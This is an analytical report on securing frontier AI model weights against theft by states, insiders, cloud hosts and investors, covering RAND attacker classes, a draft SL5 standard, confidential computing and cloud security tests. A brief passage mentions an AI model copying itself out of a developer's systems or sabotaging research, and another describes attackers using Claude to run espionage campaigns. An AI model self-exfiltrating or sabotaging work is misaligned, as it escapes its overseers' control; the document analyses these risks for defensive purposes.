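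False alarms also make later warnings less credible. In the spring of 1973, Israel partly mobilized for an Egyptian attack that did not come. Its head of military intelligence had said that war was unlikely, which gave him more authority when he repeated that judgment in the autumn.

Stolen weights are so hard to recover that a developer should accept many false alarms to prevent one theft. The developer can avoid some of this tradeoff between false alarms and missed thefts by encrypting the weights so that the host can't read them. This encryption can stay on all the time, so nobody has to decide when to turn it on.

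### Betts on inevitable failure

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts argued that better methods could reduce intelligence failures but never end them, because the evidence is usually ambiguous and each remedy brings its own problems. Assuming the worst is expensive and can provoke the adversary. Appointing someone to argue against the prevailing view helps at first, but officials stop listening once the objections become routine. Betts also argued that in the best-known failures, decision makers made the crucial mistakes most often, and the people who gathered the information seldom did.

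Omand's account of the warning process makes the conclusion plausible. He describes seven stages, from whether evidence of the adversary's plans exists to whether the government can act on a warning. If each stage works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all seven work only about 70 percent of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70).

One objection is that officials can use the word "inevitable" to excuse avoidable mistakes. Betts's argument concerns failure in general, and it doesn't excuse any particular case or mean that the rate of failure is fixed. Satellites, for example, ended the dispute over the number of Soviet ICBMs after years of argument about the same thin evidence had failed to settle it.

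Betts recommended what he called tolerance for disaster. If some warnings will fail, governments should choose policies that let them survive a wrong judgment. A developer that trusts its host can follow this advice by limiting the damage one bad judgment would do, for instance by keeping its most dangerous model off the host's machines.

### How far companies resemble states

Most of the evidence so far concerns governments, which can go to war without anyone's permission. No court can reliably make a great power keep a promise. By contrast, a cloud company that steals from a customer can be sued, and its employees can face prison. Its managers would also need help from staff who might refuse or report them. A partner that owns part of the developer would damage its own investment by stealing from it. If it holds 15 percent and the theft lowers the developer's value by $10 billion, the partner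 loses $1.5 billion before any lawsuit.

Rosato's pessimism about great powers therefore applies only partly to companies. A large company's leaders are probably less likely to decide to steal than a state with a similar opportunity is to attack. The difference is smaller when a technician acts alone and may ignore the company's interests, or when a government orders the company to hand something over.

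In another respect, companies are harder to assess than states. Missile launchers stand in the open, and in 1961 analysts thought a Soviet launch site would take at least 18 months to build, which helped them forecast two years ahead. But a cloud company can give an employee administrator rights in minutes, and satellites can't detect the change. The developer's engineers can inspect only what the contract and the cloud company allow. Customers and the public usually see less, perhaps a certificate or an auditor's summary.

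A period without known incidents is also harder to interpret for theft than for war. Everyone notices a war, so if none is recorded, we can assume none happened. The victim of a copied file may notice nothing, so the absence of known thefts by cloud companies could mean that they don't steal or that nobody has caught them.

How much the silence is worth depends on the chance of detection. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a host has stolen a model. If the developer would detect 90 percent of such thefts and has detected none, the chance falls to about 1 percent:

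0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.01

If it would detect only 20 percent of them, the chance falls only to about 8 percent:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08

A developer that cites its host's clean record should therefore also say how likely it would have been to notice a theft.

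## How AI security standards describe attackers

Most of the analysts in these historical cases knew which country they were assessing, but an AI developer has to describe its attackers in words outsiders can understand before it knows who those attackers will be. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) sorted attacks into five classes and proposed a level of protection against each. RAND wanted companies and governments to have a shared way of describing security, arguing that if each company relied only on its own private threat model, one security team's unusual view could affect people far outside the company.

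They interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. The rest included government security specialists, people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

### Five classes of attack

RAND calls its classes operational capacity categories and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each covers attacks roughly comparable to what a certain number of people could do with a certain amount of time and money:

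| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | Leading criminal groups; also insiders |
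| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The classes describe single operations rather than the organizations behind them. An attack that an experienced hacker sends to thousands of random targets counts as OC1. A capable group's operation counts as OC2 when the target is a low priority. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5.

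The class of an attack therefore depends partly on how much the attacker wants the target. Suppose a state could spend $1 billion on stealing a model but thinks the model is worth only a $5 million effort. The developer then faces an OC4 operation. If the model becomes more valuable, the same state may mount an OC5 operation without gaining any new capability. A developer that prepares for OC4 but not OC5 is judging the attacker's priorities, even though it has described the attacker only by its staff and budget.

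Insiders fit the scale badly. A disgruntled researcher has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal groups that have the opposite strengths, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. But the defenses only partly overlap, so a developer could be well protected against one group but not the other.

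A compute provider fits RAND's attacker classes even less well. It may have the staff and money of one of the higher classes, and it starts with more access than any outside hacker, but it lacks a state's legal cover. RAND advises readers to pick the closest class and adjust their defenses where the attacker differs from it, and for a compute provider those adjustments would matter more than the choice of class.

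### From attack routes to security levels

RAND next listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. A few involve outside companies, such as vendors with access to information. Most of the 38 have worked in real attacks. RAND also included some that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work soon, and a few that several experts vouched for based on non-public evidence.

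The experts then scored each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class. The score is a rough likelihood that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them. A flaw that lets an attacker run programs on an office laptop, for example, counts only if it helps them get closer to the weights.

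These scores helped RAND decide what belongs in each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should withstand the attack class with the same number. A defense against a particular route belongs in the lowest level whose attack class scores above 1 on that route. Take a route with these invented scores:

| OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The defense against it first appears in SL4, so a company can reach SL3 without that defense. Eight of the 38 routes follow this pattern, scoring 1 for the three lower classes and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. The rule was only a starting point, and the researchers also asked the experts how the defenses work together and where a company needs a second layer in case the first fails.

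A score of 1 means that success is unlikely but possible. The rule for assigning defenses to levels treats unlikely success the same as impossible success, much as an analyst who rounds a small chance of hostility down to zero removes a country from Singer's formula. This difference matters more as attempts increase, because, as RAND points out, if many groups in a class try, the chance that one of them succeeds is higher than the score for a single operation indicates. The scores don't account for how many groups will try, which depends on what attackers want.

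The experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers, so the upper levels, which matter most for the most dangerous models, rest on the least certain scores. Their answers also varied widely on routes outside ordinary hacking, such as break-ins, bribery and supply chain tampering. Several national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND therefore warns that its scores may be too low, particularly for states.

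### A judgment of willingness in the scores

RAND presents the scores as a capability assessment, but its instructions asked the experts to consider the attacker's willingness too. The likelihood they estimated combines the chance that the target has the weakness, the chance that the attacker can exploit it, and the chance of "the attacker being willing to move forward with executing it", given the costs and risks.

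Some invented numbers show how much the last part can matter. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the weakness exists and an 80 percent chance that the attacker could exploit it. On ability alone, the attack would succeed 72 percent of the time. If there is only a 5 percent chance that the attacker would dare to try, the likelihood falls to

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

That would presumably earn a score of 1, and the level would no longer include the defense. An armed break-in is a plausible example. A major state certainly has soldiers who could storm an office building, so the main uncertainty is whether it would send them.

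This is a narrow kind of intent. The experts had to assume that the attacker wanted the weights and judge how far it would go to get them. The score therefore reflects the attacker's willingness to take risks but not whether it wants to steal the weights. A cloud company gets no credit for being friendly, because the experts would have to judge what it would do if it had decided to take them.

Including willingness is reasonable, since otherwise the higher levels would have to withstand an attack by an army. But the published score combines willingness and ability in one number. In 1962, American analysts thought the Soviets would consider a missile base in Cuba too risky, and someone scoring attacks on a data center could underestimate an attacker's willingness in the same way. If the two scores were separate, a reader could revise the willingness score when a war began without changing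 the ability score.

RAND also assumes in most of its analysis that a state attacker is foreign and works in secret. It warns that protection will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically.

### How later standards use the classes

The top class has since become the basis of a draft standard. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a company would need to reach the highest level, SL5. They belong to a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

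The draft, published in March, adopts the OC5 description of attackers as 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its focus on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and secure chips, matches the military planners' argument about lead times.

Thiergart and colleagues also explain why anyone would spend so much. They expect the main users of SL5 to be companies close to automating AI research, and say states would have strong incentives to obtain those companies' models or keep them from rivals. They use incentives to determine when a company needs SL5 and capability to determine what SL5 must withstand, which seems sensible.

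One proposed defense, which doesn't depend on the attacker's motive, is for the company to keep the weights in isolated enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the limit is 1 million bits per second. Copying the weights over that connection would take 16 million seconds, about six months. The limit slows down a foreign spy and a trusted engineer equally, but either could avoid it by carrying off the storage drives, if they were able to.

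The attacker's aims still affect other parts of the draft. The choice of building rules depends on whether a company is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage and stolen research. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research as a kind of insider. Many of the defenses against states would help against such a model, but this version has no measures designed specifically for it.

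In July 2026, RAND applied its five attack classes to a different asset, the techniques and know-how that go into building a model. A thief has to copy a great deal of data to steal a model's weights, but an employee can give away a good idea in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) keeps the classes word for word, lists 44 attack routes, and defines a separate set of five levels for protecting ideas.

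Their experts judged some routes feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees who reveal confidential information. These routes work mainly because the defender has made a mistake, so the attacker's class matters little. A company worried about them would learn more from checking its own security practices than from estimating an attacker's budget.

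Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice of level to the company. They say a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas if it thinks adversaries are more likely to go after the weights. The company first judges what adversaries want, and the capability classes then determine which defenses it needs. They also note that a stolen technique is of little use to a thief without the computers, data and engineers to apply it. A cloud company that trains its own models has all of these.

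Scores from the 2024 and 2026 reports may not mean quite the same thing. In 2024 the experts estimated how likely an attack was to succeed. In 2026 they answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals to a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 3 in the 2026 report could therefore mean that the experts were evenly split, rather than that the attack works about half the time.

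### How developers and the EU name attackers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers that have published safety policies. These policies differ in how directly they describe attackers.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, as listed by METR) uses RAND's security levels. It recommends, but does not promise, protection roughly in line with SL2 for some dangerous abilities, rising to about SL4 for models that could take over most AI research from people. Readers can look up what those levels are supposed to withstand, but using them also means accepting the assumptions behind them, including the odd grouping of insiders with criminals and the experts' guesses about attackers' willingness.

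The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bases its safeguards on how dangerous a model is. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. These thresholds identify which models need protection, but not who might steal them. This version may soon be replaced, since OpenAI was preparing another in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

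OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a model's autonomous conduct as loss of control if the same conduct by a human would be a crime, such as theft or extortion. This classification depends on what the model did, so nobody has to establish a motive.

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should specify which attackers their security is meant to stop. They must include outside attackers not backed by a state, insiders, and any other attackers they expect. Developers choose how to describe these attackers, so two companies could follow the code and still give descriptions that are hard to compare.

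| Wording | Used by | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | RAND; Thiergart and colleagues | Capability | Whether anyone would spend that much on this target |
| Top-priority operations | RAND; Thiergart and colleagues | Intent | Which targets will become priorities |
| SL2 to SL4 | Google DeepMind | Mostly capability; SL3 and above add insiders' access | How willing the experts thought attackers were |
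| High and Critical | OpenAI | The model, not the attacker | Who the attackers are |
| Outside threats with no state behind them | EU code | Access and sponsorship | How capable they are |
| Insiders | RAND; EU code | Access | Whether partners' staff count |
| Other expected attackers | EU code | Intent | Why the developer expects them |

Many phrases that seem to describe attackers' skill describe something else. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes Anthropic's phrase "corporate espionage teams", which identifies attackers by their purpose without specifying how skilled they are.

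The EU code's wording on outsiders is particularly hard to apply to partners. A large cloud company has no state behind it, but it probably employs more computer specialists than many intelligence agencies. On one reading, the wording covers the cloud company as well as a teenage hacker. On another, it excludes the company because a friendly company is not a threat. On that reading, people who disagree about the company's intentions would also disagree about what the developer had promised.

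### Where protection stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below RAND's security level 3, citing security reviews and two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop states.

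Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason for caution, but outsiders may miss weaknesses as well as defenses, so it doesn't show which way the assessments erred. Anthropic had already conceded much of the point in August. As Faisal recounts, its risk report put sophisticated insiders and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no leading developer met the standard it thought necessary.

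An earlier commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also put the leading companies at roughly level 3. It described a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorized group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the group reportedly got in through access that an outside contractor already had.

News reports of the December findings tended to simplify what level 3 means. Mehta (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that the companies' safeguards might work against "cybercriminals and other non-state attackers". Level 3 corresponds to attacks by about ten professionals with up to $1 million, plus insiders, but some non-state actors, such as cloud companies, have far more people and money than that. The description also leaves out insiders, although Anthropic's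 own report suggests that they are one of the threats against which protection falls short.

According to Mehta, Rosen believes that to reach the higher levels, companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow their research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

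### When AI lends skill to weak attackers

RAND's lower classes separate attackers by skill and labor, which AI can now partly supply. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic researchers (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches what each user asked the Claude models to do against a standard catalog of hacking techniques, and gives each user a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

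Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. Anthropic's shorter account, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), adds that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second.

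The riskiest users differed from the rest by using AI inside networks they had already broken into. Only 54 of the 832 users used it to move between machines in a victim's network, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. A group that had set up Claude to carry out long stretches of an espionage campaign by itself received the top score of 100. That group used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk users did.

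These figures don't show that skill has stopped mattering. The researchers studied only people whom Anthropic had caught and knew enough about to classify, and better detection may explain part of the rise. Their score is meant to measure how concerning someone's use of AI is, not whether the attack would work. A highly skilled hacker may need little help from a model, which alone would weaken the link between skill and the score.

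Guru and colleagues add the parts of their score instead of multiplying them, so that harmless intent doesn't hide a dangerous result. Their example is an inexperienced user who experiments with an AI coding tool and accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself.

Anthropic's later report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes the stronger claim that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. A political activist with stolen access to AI models, several criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Investigators can no longer rely on an attack's sophistication to identify who is behind it.

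In one case, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, a criminal broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical, so they show what some attackers can now do but not how many can do it.

RAND's definitions can still apply when AI agents do some of the work, because they compare an attack to the work of a number of people and don't require those people to exist. If AI agents can do nine-tenths of what ten professionals would do in six months, one person could do the rest in the same time, and that person's attack would belong in OC3. The class would still describe the attack correctly, but the phrase "cybercrime syndicates" in its title would no longer describe who might be behind it.

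The definitions are less clear about whether the ten professionals have AI agents too. If they do, OC3 attacks have become stronger since 2024, and a route that scored 1 then might score 2 now. SL3 would then require a defense against that route, and a company that had met SL3 could fall below it without changing anything. RAND said in 2024 that its scores covered only what was feasible at the time, so a developer that relies on them should check whether they still hold.

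When more attackers are capable, there will probably also be more attempts. If each serious attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent with ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 87 percent with forty (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The developer's risk more than doubles, even though no single attacker has improved.

The descriptions of the upper attacker classes should stay more accurate. A chatbot can't provide a criminal with legal cover, a wiretap on a national telephone network, or an agent who has spent ten years working for a supplier. AI also can't put an outsider inside a data center, though it can help steal the password of someone who works there.

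Insiders may gain the most from AI models. RAND put them in OC3 on the assumption that they had significant access but much less expertise than a criminal group. An employee with access who wants the weights can now get much of the missing expertise from an AI model, and so can a technician at the company that owns the servers.

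## What compute providers and investors are able to do

Amazon, Google or Microsoft usually owns the servers that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Each of the three also owns part of at least one of the two developers and builds its own AI models.

### Who hosts and who owns

Amazon and Google together owned 28 percent of Anthropic (14.6 and 13.4 percent respectively) when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to figures from Anthropic's final prospectus reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. If Amazon also exchanged all of its notes, a form of loan, for shares, its stake would rise to 23.6 percent. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on computing with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

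Other suppliers also bought Anthropic stock. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) lists AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as buyers of $26 billion of new shares, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. SpaceX rents capacity on two computer clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The contract runs until May 2029, but either side can cancel it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

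*What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (om.co, 2026) reports that Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI at the end of March 2026. Until the companies renegotiated their contract in April, Microsoft also had a near-exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud. Amazon can now sell them too, but the Polish technology site CentrumXP reports that OpenAI has committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about 11 percent, in the quarter that ended in September.

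Amazon has put $50 billion into OpenAI for a stake of about 5 percent, so it now owns part of both developers. In OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), the company announced Amazon's investment along with $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The main arrangements are:

| Company | Hosts | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Both | 14.6% | About 5% | Nova |
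| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | None known | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Both | Smaller | About 27% | MAI |
| Nvidia | Neither, but makes many of the chips | At least $10 billion of stock | $30 billion invested | Nemotron |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | None known | None known | Grok |

Google and Meta train their models largely on their own machines, but even they rent some chips from "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in AI computing. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft do too. A developer that signs with a large cloud company could therefore have some of its work run in a building that a third company operates, unless the contract forbids it.

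### Why a model has to be readable to run

A developer can encrypt its weights while they are stored on a drive or sent over a network, so a host that copied them then would get useless data. But a chip can't do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers. If a weight of 0.5 is encrypted as 8,231, multiplying it by 6 gives 49,386 instead of 3. Some forms of encryption do allow arithmetic, but they are far too slow for a large model. So the weights have to be readable somewhere in the host's machine whenever the model is running.

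The host's access to that readable copy depends on what it controls. It controls the building, so it decides who enters and what equipment they bring. Someone who pulls a drive out of a rack gets only encrypted data if the developer keeps the key elsewhere, but staff who can handle a running machine have opportunities that no remote hacker has. The host also repairs and replaces the hardware and installs the firmware, the built-in software that starts before anything the customer loads. On an ordinary cloud, it also runs the management software that starts customers' virtual machines, moves them between computers and can usually read their memory.

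A developer can avoid some of this by renting whole machines, known as bare metal, and running its own software on them. The host still keeps the building and the hardware, and sometimes a separate computer inside the rented machine. Nanos and colleagues describe network cards with their own processor, memory and operating system, which providers use to isolate customers from one another. Customers are not supposed to have access to these cards, and erasing the main computer doesn't erase them.

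What a host can do also depends on whether "the host" means one employee or the whole company. A guard may have only physical access, and an engineer in another city only administrator access. Dividing access this way works well against a single dishonest person, but less well if senior managers want the weights, because they can change who has which access.

### Amazon's claim about its staff

Amazon says its cloud division, AWS, has done more than divide powers among its staff. AWS runs its servers on a system called Nitro, which moves management tasks onto separate chips. According to AWS, Nitro has no mechanism for any employee, however senior, to log in to a server or read a customer's data there. Engineers maintain the machines through a limited set of commands, each of which requires authorization and is logged.

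AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review these claims, and NCC Group reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps in the design that would undermine them. That is better evidence than AWS's word alone. But a review of the system's architecture can't establish that every server follows the design, or that the design is still sound three years later. The claims also concern what employees can do through the system's administrative commands, and someone who tampers with the hardware doesn't need those commands.

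The claims also don't rule out AWS itself deciding to read the weights. Nitro servers run only software that AWS has tested and signed, which stops a rogue engineer from installing a spying tool, but AWS could in principle sign such a tool. If a release needed approval from five people, four dishonest engineers could not get it through, but an executive who appoints all five might. AWS's claim that no employee can read the weights could therefore be true even if AWS as a company could read them. A developer that wants to promise protection from its host needs the stronger claim that AWS itself can't.

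Even the first claim covers only Amazon. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX run different systems, and a good result for Nitro says nothing about them.

### Confidential computing and its limits

Engineers developed confidential computing to protect data even from the company that runs the machine. The processor sets aside an area of memory that the host's software can't read. Before sending anything secret there, the developer checks the area remotely, a step called attestation:

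1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the protected area starts up, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software inside it and signs the fingerprint with that key.
3. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects.
4. If they match, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights.

If the host has altered the software, the fingerprint is different and the developer withholds the key, so the host has only an encrypted file.

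Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs applied this idea to language models in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Their design keeps the weights and users' messages encrypted except inside protected areas that have passed attestation. They also discuss how such a system can fail, for example through hardware flaws or bugs in the software inside the protected area.

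Their paper is only weak evidence about how exposed the weights were. Companies seldom design protections they already have, so the published design suggests that an ordinary data center cannot keep weights from its owner, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's hosts had installed.

The draft SL5 standard gives more specific grounds for doubt. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the ordinary processor beside them to keep the host out, so a flaw in that processor can expose the model. They also note that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand. That exclusion, though sensible for a customer worried about remote hackers, is a serious gap for one worried about the host, whose staff can open the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers exploited this gap to defeat the protections on current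 Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can shut out the host without help from another processor. Such a chip would decrypt data only inside itself, encrypt results before they left, and resist tampering. Even then, an attacker might extract data by combining several operations that are each allowed. The task force considers two solutions promising. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require customers to trust the ordinary processor. Chip makers take years to develop new security features, so a developer that wants them has to ask while the chip is still being designed.

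The developer also has to trust whoever made the chip and its secret key. If Microsoft owns a machine with Nvidia chips, it would need Nvidia's help or a flaw in the design to forge an attestation. But Google and Amazon design many of the AI chips they rent to Anthropic. If the same company controls both the machine and the key, it is vouching for its own machine. Independent inspection of how the host designs its chips and handles their keys would help, much as NCC Group's review did for Nitro.

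### Tests of 25 AI clouds

Outsiders rarely get to test a host's security, but SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, tested 25 AI cloud providers between April and July 2026. Nanos and colleagues report that they examined 32 clusters using customer-level access and publicly known flaws, and still found many "dead simple" weaknesses.

One provider had given customers a monitoring page that relied on a key to every customer's activity records. The testers could see how busy other customers' chips were and what some of their projects were called. Those customers included banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency. At another provider, software more than two years out of date let the testers run programs on a second customer's machines. (They had arranged to be the second customer too.)

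Most of the tests measured how well providers keep customers apart. This matters to a developer that shares a cloud with strangers, but it shows little about what the provider's own staff can reach. At one provider, however, testing showed that a single key belonging to the provider gave full administrator rights on every machine in the cluster. An employee who misused that key or a hacker who stole it could take over any of those machines.

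These results don't show how common the problems are, because Nanos and colleagues describe the most alarming cases without counting how many of the 25 providers had each fault. Providers fixed or promised to fix what the testers reported. Even Microsoft's Azure, one of the largest clouds, ran an Nvidia driver older than the recommended minimum, though it passed several other checks.

Leading AI developers are more careful than most customers. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent bare metal and generally give a neocloud's staff read-only access. This prevents the staff from altering anything, which rules out many attacks. But anyone who can read the weights can copy them, so protection against theft depends on what the staff are allowed to read.

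### What investors can ask for

An investor that owns no servers has none of these routes to the weights. Its power comes mostly from supplying what the developer needs. RAND's list of ways to steal weights separates organizational leverage over the developer, such as a funder's ability to withhold the next payment, from approved access, which an outside organization already has and might misuse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have some of both.

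Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic but have no votes, the usual source of shareholder power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders control 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the board. A contract also caps Google's stake in Anthropic, according to court documents that Fortune (2026) described before the share sale.

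OpenAI's history suggests that investors can influence a company without votes. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to go, and Altman was back in the job within five days. Their loyalty to Altman explains much of this, but the threat was believable because Microsoft was ready to hire them all and had enough money and computers to do so.

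Control of future computing power may be the strongest leverage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public and roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. The cash would cover about 16 percent of the commitments, and Anthropic has to earn or raise the rest. Lichtenberg reports that about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' own marketplaces. Anthropic also warns investors that these companies may put their own computing needs, or those of rivals they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Without breaking into anything, a cloud company could do Anthropic great damage by delivering chips late.

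Amazon's investment in OpenAI shows how an investor can time its payments. Amazon paid $15 billion in February 2026 and made another $35 billion conditional on OpenAI going public or achieving a major technical breakthrough. Amazon paid the rest even though neither had happened. It agreed to do so only after OpenAI's new contract with Microsoft had cleared the way for a fuller partnership with AWS, according to 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese article based on *Financial Times* reporting. OpenAI had its own reasons to want a looser contract with Microsoft, so Amazon was hardly coercing it. But an investor in the same position could ask for something that affects security, such as early access to an unreleased model.

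A developer finds it harder to refuse an investor when few others are offering money. OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

### Secrets and concessions

Partners can learn a lot without access to the model weights. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and that they may learn things about its operations that help their competing products. US Federal Trade Commission staff investigated these partnerships and reported in January 2025 that the partnerships can give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack.

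A host can even estimate the scale of a customer's next model from its own billing records. The amount of computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the developer achieves, times the duration. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the host knows that customers typically achieve 40 percent of that speed. The run then takes about

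100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

A rival could use the number of machines a developer rents to judge how far ahead the developer is likely to be. Encryption doesn't hide this number, because the host has to know how many machines it is renting out.

Some partners have permission to use the model. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Microsoft has little reason to steal models it is already allowed to use, though a partner licensed to use a model for one purpose could still be tempted to use it for another. If a partner has its own copy of the weights, the weights are also no more secure than that partner's systems.

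Different defenses work against each kind of loss:

| What the partner obtains | What it needs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Access to them in readable form | Confidential computing, tamper-resistant hardware |
| The scale and timing of training | Billing and power records | Using several hosts; contract terms on who may see the records |
| Research techniques | Contact with the developer's engineers | Sharing less, and only with named people |
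| A concession, such as early access | Something the developer needs | Other sources of money and computing power |

A commitment that covers only the theft of weights doesn't address the other three. That limit may be sensible, since a rival that learns the size of a training run has not gained a dangerous model. But concessions can also put the weights at risk. If a developer lets a host's engineers work on its running systems in exchange for earlier delivery of chips, more people could copy the model, even though nobody has broken a rule.

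### When someone else uses the partner's access

A partner's intentions don't matter if somebody else is using its access. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government obtained a key that Microsoft used to verify customers' identities. They used it to read email at about two dozen organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The next year, a government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it, and reported that the company still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

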